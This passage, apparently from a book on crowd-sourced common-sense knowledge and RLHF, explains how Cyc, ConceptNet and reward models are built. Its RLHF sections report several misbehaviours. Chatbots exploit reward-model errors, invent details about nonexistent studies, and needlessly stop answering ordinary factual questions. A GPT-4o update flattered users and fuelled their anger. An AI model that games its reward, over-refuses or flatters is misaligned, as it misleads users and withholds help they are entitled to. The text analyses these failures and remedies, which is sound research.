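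*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 30 per cent of crowd workers used a language model to summarise a text when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut the figure by about half. The estimate comes from a writing task, where a chatbot saves a lot of effort, so it may be too high for people who only choose between two answers.

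The summaries written with AI were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries included less of the essential information. An employer who checks only the quality of each piece of work therefore has little reason to object to AI use, even though the dataset loses the variety that human annotators were supposed to provide.

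## Turning the answers into a working system

Once a project has collected and checked its contributions, its developers have to build something that uses them. Cyc's staff built a program that reasons from the project's assertions, and Open Mind's team built a network for other programs to consult. RLHF developers build a reward model and use it to train a chatbot. All of these systems contain human mistakes, but a mistake in a reward model can do more damage because the chatbot learns to give whatever answers the model scores highly.

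### From a rule to a conclusion in Cyc

An inference program can answer a question by working backwards from it. If a user asks whether a penguin called Percy can fly by flapping its wings, the program looks for a rule whose conclusion matches, and finds the rule that a flightless bird cannot fly that way. It substitutes Percy for the variable ?BIRD and then has to show that Percy is a flightless bird. If the knowledge base contains the assertions that Percy is a penguin and that penguins are flightless birds, the answer is no. The staff can read each step, so if the answer is wrong, they can find the faulty assertion and correct it.

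Lenat and colleagues describe a single rule that covers the thousand or so occupations in Cyc by treating any two as probably unrelated unless one is a specialisation of the other. With this rule and about a thousand simple entries, such as "Surgeons are doctors", the program can infer that surgeons are rarely masons. Writing out every such pair would have taken another million rules.

By 1995 Cyc had derived and stored millions of further conclusions. But the team had given up the guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its assertions, in exchange for a more expressive language and faster answers. So when Cyc failed to answer a question, the knowledge might be missing, or the search might not have reached it.

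### From a sentence to a link in ConceptNet

Open Mind's contributors wrote in English, so the software had to extract the structure that Cyc's staff supplied by hand. Havasi and colleagues describe how ConceptNet 3 extracts it from sentences such as "A steering wheel is part of a car."

The software corrects common misspellings and breaks up sentences with several clauses. It then compares the sentence with an ordered list of patterns, many of which match the fill-in templates on Open Mind's website. This sentence fits the pattern "*noun phrase* is part of *noun phrase*", which produces a link labelled PartOf. ConceptNet 3 had 21 such basic relations, plus a vague one, ConceptuallyRelatedTo, for sentences the software could not parse.

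Next, the software matches each of the two phrases to a concept. It removes punctuation and minor words such as "a", reduces the remaining words to their stems, and sorts the stems alphabetically. "A steering wheel" becomes "steer wheel", and "an endangered species of plant" becomes "endang plant speci". Someone who writes "a species of endangered plants" therefore adds to the same concept. The method also wrongly merges phrases such as "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which have the same stems. The developers knew that it would group some unrelated phrases, but found this level of detail suitable for reasoning about ordinary language.

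The finished link connects "steer wheel" to "car". It carries a reliability score and a reference to the original sentence, which helps the software turn links back into readable English. A program can look up "car" and retrieve its parts, but the link lacks the variables and conditions of a CycL rule. It doesn't specify whether every car has a steering wheel, or what happens if someone removes it.

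### Filling the gaps with AnalogySpace

Open Mind Commons chose some of its questions by guessing what was missing from the network. *AnalogySpace* (Speer, Havasi and Lieberman, 2008) described the method behind those guesses.

They arranged ConceptNet as a large table, or matrix, with a row for each concept and a column for each feature, such as "is part of a car". A cell holds a positive number if people affirmed the statement, a negative one if they denied it, and zero if nothing is known. More reliable statements get larger numbers. They left out concepts with fewer than four statements and rescaled the rows so that much-discussed concepts, such as "person", would not dominate.

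A technique called singular value decomposition then splits the matrix, A, into three:

A = U Σ Vᵀ

U relates the concepts to a set of underlying dimensions, V does the same for the features, and Σ gives each dimension's weight. Keeping only the 50 dimensions with the largest weights and multiplying the matrices back together produces an approximation of the original table. The guesses are the cells that were zero in the original table but are positive in the approximation.

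One of the paper's examples is small enough to calculate. The system knows that cats and dogs are pets with fur and tails, but it knows only of dogs that they have four legs. Without the rescaling, keeping a single dimension gives these values:

| | Is a pet | Has fur | Has a tail | Has four legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat, after | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
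| Dog, after | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.58 |

After smoothing, the cat probably has four legs, because it resembles the dog in other ways. The dog's four legs are less certain than before, because the similar cat started without them. Smoothing can also expose errors, and it identified "Books taste good" as a doubtful entry in ConceptNet.

Nobody told the program what the dimensions should mean, but the strongest one separated things people want, such as love and money, from things they don't, such as slavery and losing their keys.

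To test the guesses, 40 students and recent graduates each rated 60 statements without knowing their source. A quarter of the statements came from people, a quarter from AnalogySpace, a quarter from an older version of the method that analysed each relation separately, and a quarter were random combinations. "Generally true" scored 2, "sometimes or somewhat true" scored 1, "don't know" or "opinion" scored 0, and any other answer scored −1. People's statements averaged 1.315, AnalogySpace's 1.025, the older method's 0.882 and the random ones −0.644.

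AnalogySpace thus came much closer to human contributors than to chance. Speer and colleagues favoured its higher-scoring guesses when choosing the sample, so a typical guess would probably do worse. But the human statements in the comparison all had a reliability score of at least 2, so they were presumably better than average. AnalogySpace's lead over the older method is less certain. On a scale where each rater's average was 0 for random statements and 100 for human ones, the lead was 9.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.0 to 17.8.

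### Mindpixel's missing network and ConceptNet's word vectors

McKinstry also wanted a program that could handle questions beyond its stored items, but he closed Mindpixel without delivering the neural network he had planned. An item such as "Is air solid?" could have served as a training example, with the share of people who answered yes as the target. A successful network would have estimated that share for questions nobody had answered.

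Mindpixel probably had too little text for this. At about six words each, its 1.4 million propositions would have come to fewer than ten million words. The widely used word2vec word vectors were trained on 100 billion words from Google News. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017) combined such vectors with the network by retrofitting, which moves each word's vector closer to those of its neighbours in ConceptNet while keeping it near its original position. They retrofitted word2vec and GloVe, a second set of vectors, learned from 840 billion words of web text, and merged the results.

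The combined vectors matched human ratings of how closely words are related better than any other system tested, on all four test sets. They scored 56.1 per cent on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, compared with 48.6 per cent for word2vec alone and about 57 per cent for the average college applicant. But they scored 59.4 per cent on a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short story, which was no better than vectors learned from text alone. People got nearly every question right.

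The network therefore added usefully to knowledge about words, but much less to knowledge about how events follow from one another. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from volunteers, because by then 18.1 million of ConceptNet's 21 million links came from Wiktionary, the collaborative dictionary. The method also ignored the labels on the links, so it used the connection between "steering wheel" and "car" but not the fact that one is part of the other.

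### Training a reward model

In RLHF, the item to follow is a single comparison. An annotator has read two answers to the question about bread that failed to rise, and prefers the one about dead yeast (A) to the history of baking (B). The reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output one number instead of text, gives each answer a score, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts the scores into a prediction:

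P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the reward model predicted the annotator's choice:

loss = −log P(the chosen answer preferred to the other)

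| r_A − r_B | Predicted chance of choosing A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

After each comparison, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the chosen answer's score and lower the other's. The strength of this push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator rejected. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, that probability is 0.27 when the annotator chooses A and 0.73 when the annotator chooses B, so choices to which the model gave a low probability have more effect. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher, and the scores then reflect how divided people are.

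OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT on annotators' rankings, which it split into pairs of answers to compare. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the model overfit the training data after one pass because the same answer appeared in several pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that keeping all the comparisons from one ranking together solved the problem and saved computing time.

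### Training the chatbot against it

For the final step, optimisation, InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 requests with no human judgements attached. With the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the quantity to maximise was:

r − β log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which reduces a score of 1.5 to 1.2. The average of the logarithm over the chatbot's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the new model differs from the old one.

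OpenAI added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model overrates. The older projects had no equivalent problem. A false link such as "Books taste good" usually does no harm until a program looks it up. A false rule in Cyc can spread further, since the program may use it in many chains of reasoning, but logical inference doesn't favour false rules over true ones. Optimisation does favour a reward model's mistakes, because if two answers are equally good and the model overrates one, training makes that one more common.

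This problem comes from using human judgements as a training target, and could have arisen at Mindpixel too. Programs evolved to score well on McKinstry's proposed fitness test would have gained points by reproducing its wrong answers. But they could only have answered yes or no to stored questions, so the damage would have been limited to the questions with wrong answers. A chatbot can write an almost unlimited variety of answers, including kinds no annotator has judged.

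*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with three possible answers to one request. The starting model gives two of them 49 per cent of the time each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2 per cent of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but the reward model scores it highest. Suppose the learned scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. In theory, ideal training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one:

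| Training | Share of the rare, poor answer | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Moderate training helps, mainly because it replaces the second-best answer with the best. Stronger training makes the poor answer dominant, while the learned score keeps rising. Annotators could easily have missed the problem, because only about 4 per cent of pairs from the starting model would include the poor answer.

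### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To save money, they used a large reward model in place of human judges to supply the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

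They also tried a simpler form of optimisation called best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one. Here the gain in gold score followed the formula

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers settled on the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then held up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted was R = d(a − b log d).

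Random error alone could not easily explain the fall. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would still raise the gold score, but by less than it raised the learned score. A fall suggests that the reward model is more seriously wrong about the unusual answers that optimisation reaches.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the returns from more comparisons diminish very quickly. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each could produce. The score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per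 cent. They too used a large model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot.

Training a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve with these methods. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons from the updated model and retraining helps more, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the improvement levelled off after three rounds.

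### Which mistakes a chatbot learns

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the question of what a good result guarantees once the model becomes a target for optimisation. An experiment by Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, suggests that it guarantees rather little.

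They built one reward model from Qwen, a Chinese language model, and another from Meta's Llama. Each predicted about 80 per cent of the test comparisons correctly, but the chatbots trained against them had opposite faults. When asked about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things, chatbots trained against the Qwen reward model invented details 97 to 100 per cent of the time, though the starting models had already done so 83 to 95 per cent of the time. Chatbots trained against the Llama reward model invented details only 17 to 30 per cent of the time, but they also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The share left unanswered rose from 10 to 67 per cent for one chatbot and from 21 to 98 per cent for the other.

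Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in learned score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off without falling much, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting. Gao and colleagues had left this penalty out of most of their experiments. When they included it, it worked much like stopping the training early and did not produce a better gold score for a given amount of drift.

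The experiment also shows that a chatbot does not learn every mistake a reward model fails to penalise. Neither reward model reliably penalised answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, but neither favoured them much, and such answers did not become more common during training. Training did amplify behaviour that the reward model scored above the alternatives.

Developers can edit the reward model when they notice such a behaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, estimated the effect of an edit by checking which features of the chatbot's current answers went with a rise in score. The edits concerned four features: headings and bold text, bulleted or numbered lists, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. In 20 of 24 cases, the forecast direction was the same for all six starting chatbots, and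 it was correct in all 20. Predicting which edits would best narrow the gap between learned and gold scores was harder. The predicted ranking of edits was accurate for the first 30 training steps, but for the artificial edits in the main experiment it had reversed by step 200.

Another remedy resembles the catch trials that projects use on annotators. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* occasionally replaced the learned score with the gold score and penalized answers that the reward model had greatly overrated. Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. Real training has no gold score, so someone would have to judge the checked answers more carefully than the original annotators did.

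### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the problem, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

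OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

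Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total, the candid answer still scores higher by a quarter of a point. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher by half a point, and training will make flattery more common.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it was an "early assessment", and the company did not publish a separate test of each change. Besides the ratings, it named fresher data and improvements to memory among the changes that may have contributed.

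Independent research supports the general mechanism. For *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user expressed a false belief and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

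Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias will be stronger when the person who asked the question judges the answer, because people who hold a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects that kind of judgement. Contract annotators usually judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less reason to want agreement.

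OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used ChatGPT. But if users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on such a test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

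## What happens when contributors disagree

When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it sided with the users who liked the model against the expert testers who had doubts. Anyone who collects judgements has to make choices like this. Most projects make them in advance by picking a rule that turns many people's answers into one database entry or score. Whether the rule is good depends largely on why people disagree.

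### Four reasons for disagreeing

Some disagreements come from mistakes. Nobody disputes the answer to Mindpixel's "Is a thousand more than a billion?", so a person who answers yes has misread the question or clicked the wrong button. If contributors answered again, most of these disagreements would disappear.

Other contributors understand the same words differently. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, Lenat (1998) lists what a reader infers from "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips", including that Fred wants potato chips and that the scene takes place after their invention in 1853. A British reader pictures hot fried potatoes. An American and a Briton could therefore give opposite answers to "Are chips hot?" without disagreeing about any fact.

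*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a psychological study, found that two people picked at random often attach different concepts to the same word, especially to the names of politicians. People rarely notice these differences. Participants expected about two thirds of the others to agree with them across most levels of actual agreement. Even when almost nobody gave the same response, most believed they were in the majority. This is a problem for Mindpixel, which told contributors to answer as they thought most people would, because many of them probably just gave their own view.

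Contributors may also disagree because they know different things, and in such cases the minority can be right. Only 30% of the answers to Mindpixel's "Is the sky ever green?" were yes, but a person who has seen the northern lights has a good reason to say yes. Asking the same people again would not help, although showing them a photograph might.

Finally, contributors can disagree because they have different values. Mindpixel's "Is murder sometimes justifiable?" had a yes share of 0.6, and two people could agree on every fact about a killing and still answer differently. But they may also differ over what "murder" means. Someone who takes it to mean wrongful killing has to say no by definition, while someone who takes it to mean any deliberate killing may say yes with a tyrant in mind. To find out how much of the split comes from values, Mindpixel would have had to reword the question and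 see who changed their answer.

The projects and their successors have treated splits like this in four main ways:

| Treatment | What the system keeps of a 60–40 split over murder | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude dissenters | "Yes" | Any sign of a minority |
| Store the proportion (Mindpixel) | 0.6 | Who disagreed, and why |
| Use separate contexts (Cyc) | Both answers, each with its assumptions | How many people hold each view |
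| Fit one average score (standard RLHF) | A slightly higher score for "yes" | Who disagreed, why, and how strongly they felt |

Excluding dissenters works well when they have made errors, but badly when they disagree for other reasons. Mindpixel penalised people for answering against the majority, which would have caught the careless but also the person who had seen a green sky. When the disagreement is about values, exclusion makes the organisers' opinions look like a standard of quality. OpenAI favoured candidates who flagged the same text as sensitive as its own researchers did, and some of those who failed may have been careful people who disagreed about what is offensive.

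### Mindpixel's truth values

Mindpixel penalised dissenters but still counted their answers in each item's truth value, the share of yes answers it stored. These values ranged from 1.0 for "Should you brush your teeth everyday?" to 0.0 for the question about a thousand and a billion. The murder question had a value of 0.6, which a program can at least use to avoid treating the answer as settled.

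We can't tell from the number whether 60 per cent of people are sure of a yes and 40 per cent are sure of a no, or whether many are torn. *Action Dynamics Reveal Parallel Competition in Decision Making* (2008), by McKinstry and the psychologists Rick Dale and Michael Spivey, reports a mouse-tracking experiment that bears on this question. In it, 141 students answered 11 Mindpixel questions. Each student clicked a box at the bottom of a screen, heard a recorded question lasting exactly two seconds, and then moved the cursor to a YES box in one top corner or a NO box in the other. The computer logged the cursor's path.

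The results include a correlation of 0.91, ignoring the sign, between a question's truth value and the average final position of the cursor. Every movement ended on one of the two boxes, so the average final position is little more than the share of students who clicked NO. The correlation therefore mostly shows that new respondents split in much the same way as Mindpixel's users had. This is useful to know because Mindpixel's figures came from whoever happened to visit a website.

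The paths give more information about individuals. McKinstry and colleagues measured how disordered each path was by finding runs of three successive sideways movements that resembled one another and checking how often the resemblance continued into a fourth movement. The less often it did, the more disordered the path. Paths were most disordered for the questions that divided people most evenly, so some of the students who said no to the murder question may have come close to saying yes.

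The evidence for this is thin because it rests on differences among only 11 questions. Evenly split questions may also be harder to understand, which would make people waver for another reason. But if the finding is right, a proportion such as 0.6 reflects both disagreement between people and each person's own doubt.

Students who answered no also moved the cursor more slowly than students who answered yes, and their paths tended to bend further towards the opposite box. The researchers conclude that people start with a bias towards accepting a statement and have to overcome it before they can reject it. If so, hurried contributors would wrongly answer yes more often than they wrongly answer no, and Mindpixel's truth values for false statements would be a little too high. The experiment measured cursor paths rather than wrong answers, so it does not settle whether this happened.

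A proportion also doesn't show why people disagreed. "Is westlife a pop group?" stood at 0.5 mostly because people had never heard of the band, yet its entry looks much like the one for murder. ConceptNet kept a little more information. Its website lists 63 contributors for the statement that a dog can bark. With user names, a researcher can check whether the same people repeatedly side with one another, which would suggest a shared outlook rather than random mistakes. However, ConceptNet lists only supporters, and many statements have very few.

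### Cyc's microtheories

A contradiction causes more trouble for a program that reasons by logic than for a table of percentages, because classical logic can derive anything from a statement and its denial. Until 1989, Cyc's staff tried to fit every assertion into a single world. Lenat recalls that this became harder as the knowledge base grew, and that when it passed 100,000 rules they divided it into hundreds of contexts called microtheories.

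Cycorp's glossary entry *Microtheory* defines a microtheory as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. Assertions within one microtheory should be consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. *Microtheories*, which recommends the method to scholars in the humanities, calls this local consistency and points out that one could not expect any other kind from a knowledge base with millions of everyday facts.

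Lenat (1995) illustrates the idea with Cyc's assertion that you can usually see people's noses, which belongs to a context that assumes, among other things, adequate light. Another context describes total darkness and contains the assertion that you cannot see anything. A program that uses the assertion about noses in a different context must also bring in the assumption about light. During a power cut at night that assumption fails, so the program does not conclude that anyone's nose is visible.

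Contexts can hold disagreements between people in the same way. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023, some of which represented the beliefs of a particular person or group. The 1998 paper makes culture one of twelve dimensions along which contexts vary, with subdivisions for politics, religion, generation, region and work. Cyc could therefore store a pacifist's answer about murder in one context and a revolutionary's in another, each with the rules that lead to it, while the other three treatments of disagreement don't keep people's reasons.

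The first version disappointed its designers. Moving assertions between contexts took so much computing that Cyc allowed only trivial cases. Writing out a context's assumptions therefore brought little immediate benefit, so the staff rarely did it. They also struggled to decide where each assertion belonged. If one context contained the rule that P implies Q and another contained P, a user asking from a third context might never get Q.

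A further weakness is that Cyc's staff decided which groups had a view and what it was. Lenat gives PoorWhiteSouthernBaptistCulture as an example of a culture worth naming, but the method does not require anyone from that group to confirm what the context contains. A microtheory also does not record how many people hold the view, so a program cannot tell a common opinion from an eccentric one.

For the knowledge that everybody was supposed to share, Lenat cared more that everyone believed it than that it was accurate. He included the rule that every animal has a mother and a father, although some lizards have no father. He accepted that many such beliefs are simplifications or even misconceptions, because a more sophisticated context could hold the precise version.

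### How much common sense people share

In 2024 Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, of the University of Pennsylvania, tried to measure how much everyone agrees on. They assembled 4,407 claims, including 581 from ConceptNet. The rest came from another AI collection, news reports, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, and people they asked for examples. *Commonsensicality*, an account from their own laboratory, CSSLab, describes how 2,046 people each judged 50 claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

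The two questions correspond to the two halves of the usual idea of common sense, that people know something and assume others know it too. Whiting and Watts combined them in one score:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 86 per cent agreed and 95 per cent expected others to, which gives a consensus of 0.73 and a score of 0.83. A 60–40 split, as on murder, gives a consensus of only 0.2, so the score could not exceed 0.45 even if everyone predicted the majority correctly.

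Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest, so the projects were right to begin with those. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* adds that people judged others' views on technical topics almost perfectly on average, but consistently overestimated agreement about religion. Age, education and politics made little difference to how well a person's judgements matched other people's, but Knowledge at Wharton reports that social perceptiveness, the ability to understand what others are thinking, did.

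Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who shared whole sets of beliefs and found that such sets were small. According to Ruomeng Liu's (2024) slides on the study, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, only about 8 per cent of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half. Whiting and Watts conclude in their abstract, which Lewis (2024) reprinted in *Who Knows*, that collective common sense is rare.

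That conclusion needs care because the test is very strict. It used a sample of 50 claims, ranging from the most commonsensical to the least, and a quarter of the sample is about 12 claims. If 81 per cent of people gave the most common response to each of 12 claims, and their responses were independent, only 8 per cent would give it to all 12. Few people can therefore agree about a long list of plain statements even when most people agree about most of them individually. However, no one had judged all 50 claims, so a statistical model filled in the missing answers. Liu notes that the model tended to overstate agreement.

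The lesson for Open Mind and Mindpixel is fairly reassuring about single facts, but a whole database of statements that most people accept may not match any actual person's beliefs.

Language models could in principle do better than a database, because they learn from text by people who disagree. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) put the same two questions to 35 models, none newer than GPT-5. They first treated each model as a survey participant and scored it on how often it agreed with the human majority and predicted it correctly. The best model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of the people, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median.

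A model can score low here without lacking common sense. Of the 21 people who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed, so a model that disagreed lost credit for siding with the other nine. The scores also weren't clearly related to popularity on Chatbot Arena. One version of GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5 in about 63 per cent of the votes there, but their common-sense scores were 78.4 and 76.8 per cent. People who choose between chatbots evidently reward other things besides common sense.

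Nguyen and colleagues then asked whether a model could represent a whole population. They treated a 70 per cent probability of "yes" from the model as 70 per cent of an imaginary public saying yes. They calculated each claim's commonsensicality in that public and compared it with the score from real people. The best correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between the scores from two random halves of the real people.

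The real gap is probably wider than the difference between those two numbers. Each half had only about 12 judgements per claim, so chance lowered the human figure. A perfect model of the population would correlate with the full sample at about 0.87, by the standard formula for reliability.

Many of the models gave nearly all the people they simulated the same opinion. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences is partly responsible, because it pushes a model towards the single answer with the highest reward. They did not compare the same models before and after such training, but the mathematics of RLHF makes their explanation plausible.

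### One score for everyone

Standard RLHF gives each answer one score, whoever judged it. Suppose that 60 per cent of people value answer A over answer B by 3 points, while the other 40 per cent value B over A by 5. Everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, so the first group picks A 95.3 per cent of the time and the second group picks it 0.7 per cent of the time:

A's share of comparisons won = 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.57

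average value of A over B = 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2

A wins 57 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 0.3 higher. On average, though, people value B 0.2 points more than A. The comparisons don't reflect this because someone who already chooses B almost every time cannot choose it much more often, however strongly they feel. If the minority valued B 50 points more than A instead of 5, A would still win 57 per cent of the comparisons.

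Optimisation then enlarges the majority. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, and β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model, is 0.1, ideal training will make the model give A about 95 per cent of the time. It would keep the 57–43 split only if β were 1. The reward model in effect records how contributors split, as a Mindpixel truth value did, and training turns that split into a nearly uniform answer.

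Not everyone will accept that B is the better answer. Averaging counts one person's 5 points as worth more than another's 3, and economists have long doubted that such comparisons between people make sense. Someone who shares this doubt can defend A as the majority's choice, but standard RLHF does not reliably follow the majority either.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They call anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model "hidden context". It might be the annotator's income, the day of the week, or whether the instructions put helpfulness or safety first. They prove that if people compare randomly chosen pairs of answers, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others.

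For example, suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. To keep the sums simple, they make no random errors. A beats each of the others in 60 per cent of comparisons, so a majority prefers it to either. But B beats C every time, which raises its average:

| Answer | Average share of wins, honest judgements | Average share of wins if the larger group ranks A, C, B |
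|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% |

With honest judgements, the reward model gives B the highest score, although it would score A above B if C were left out. If the larger group pretends to like B least, its favourite, A, comes first, as the right-hand column shows. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. An ordinary contract annotator has little reason to do so, but a company or a political campaign with many accounts on a public voting site might.

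Their example of harm is an AI adviser for college applicants, trained on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. The adviser learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but could deprive a poor student of the chance to go to college.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad such cases can get. They define distortion as the highest average value any permitted chatbot could give its users, divided by the average value the trained one gives. They score every user's values from 0 to 1 and use a separate number, here called k, for how sharply choices follow those values. The example of A and B fits this scheme when k is 5, the majority values A at 0.6 and B at 0, and the minority values A at 0 and B at 1.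 The average value is then 0.36 for A and 0.40 for B, so choosing A gives a distortion of only 1.11.

The distortion is greater when a large majority hardly cares, as in the Pell Grant case. Suppose 81 per cent of users value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 19 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. With k still at 5, A wins 50.5 per cent of comparisons, but its average value is 0.081 against 0.19 for B, a distortion of 2.3.

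Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A win rate of 50.5 per cent could equally come from a population in which everyone very slightly prefers A, and no method can distinguish the two cases using one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues prove that when k is 5, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least 2.5. For large k, the lowest achievable worst-case distortion is about k/2.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves that minimum. It drops the scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Ordinary RLHF has a worst-case distortion of at least about k, even without a limit on drift from the starting model. With such a limit, its distortion can grow exponentially with k, or be unbounded if the pairs are chosen unfavourably.

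Nash learning is safer in the worst case, but it would still choose A in both examples, because A wins more than half of the comparisons. The proofs also cover every possible population, so we can learn little from them about the loss in an actual chatbot. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the question from the average user to separate groups.

### Data and methods that keep the disagreement

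To do better, developers need to know who made each judgement and how strongly they felt, as well as which answer won. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, links every judgement to a person who has filled in a survey about their background and views. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated answers from 1 to 100, which gives some evidence of how strongly they felt.

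Open Mind's Brazilian sister project linked statements to contributors' profiles in a similar way years before PRISM. PRISM also shares a limitation with Open Mind's free sentences, because contributors to both chose their own topics. Two people in PRISM seldom judged the same answers, so it is hard to tell whether their judgments differed because of their values or their topics.

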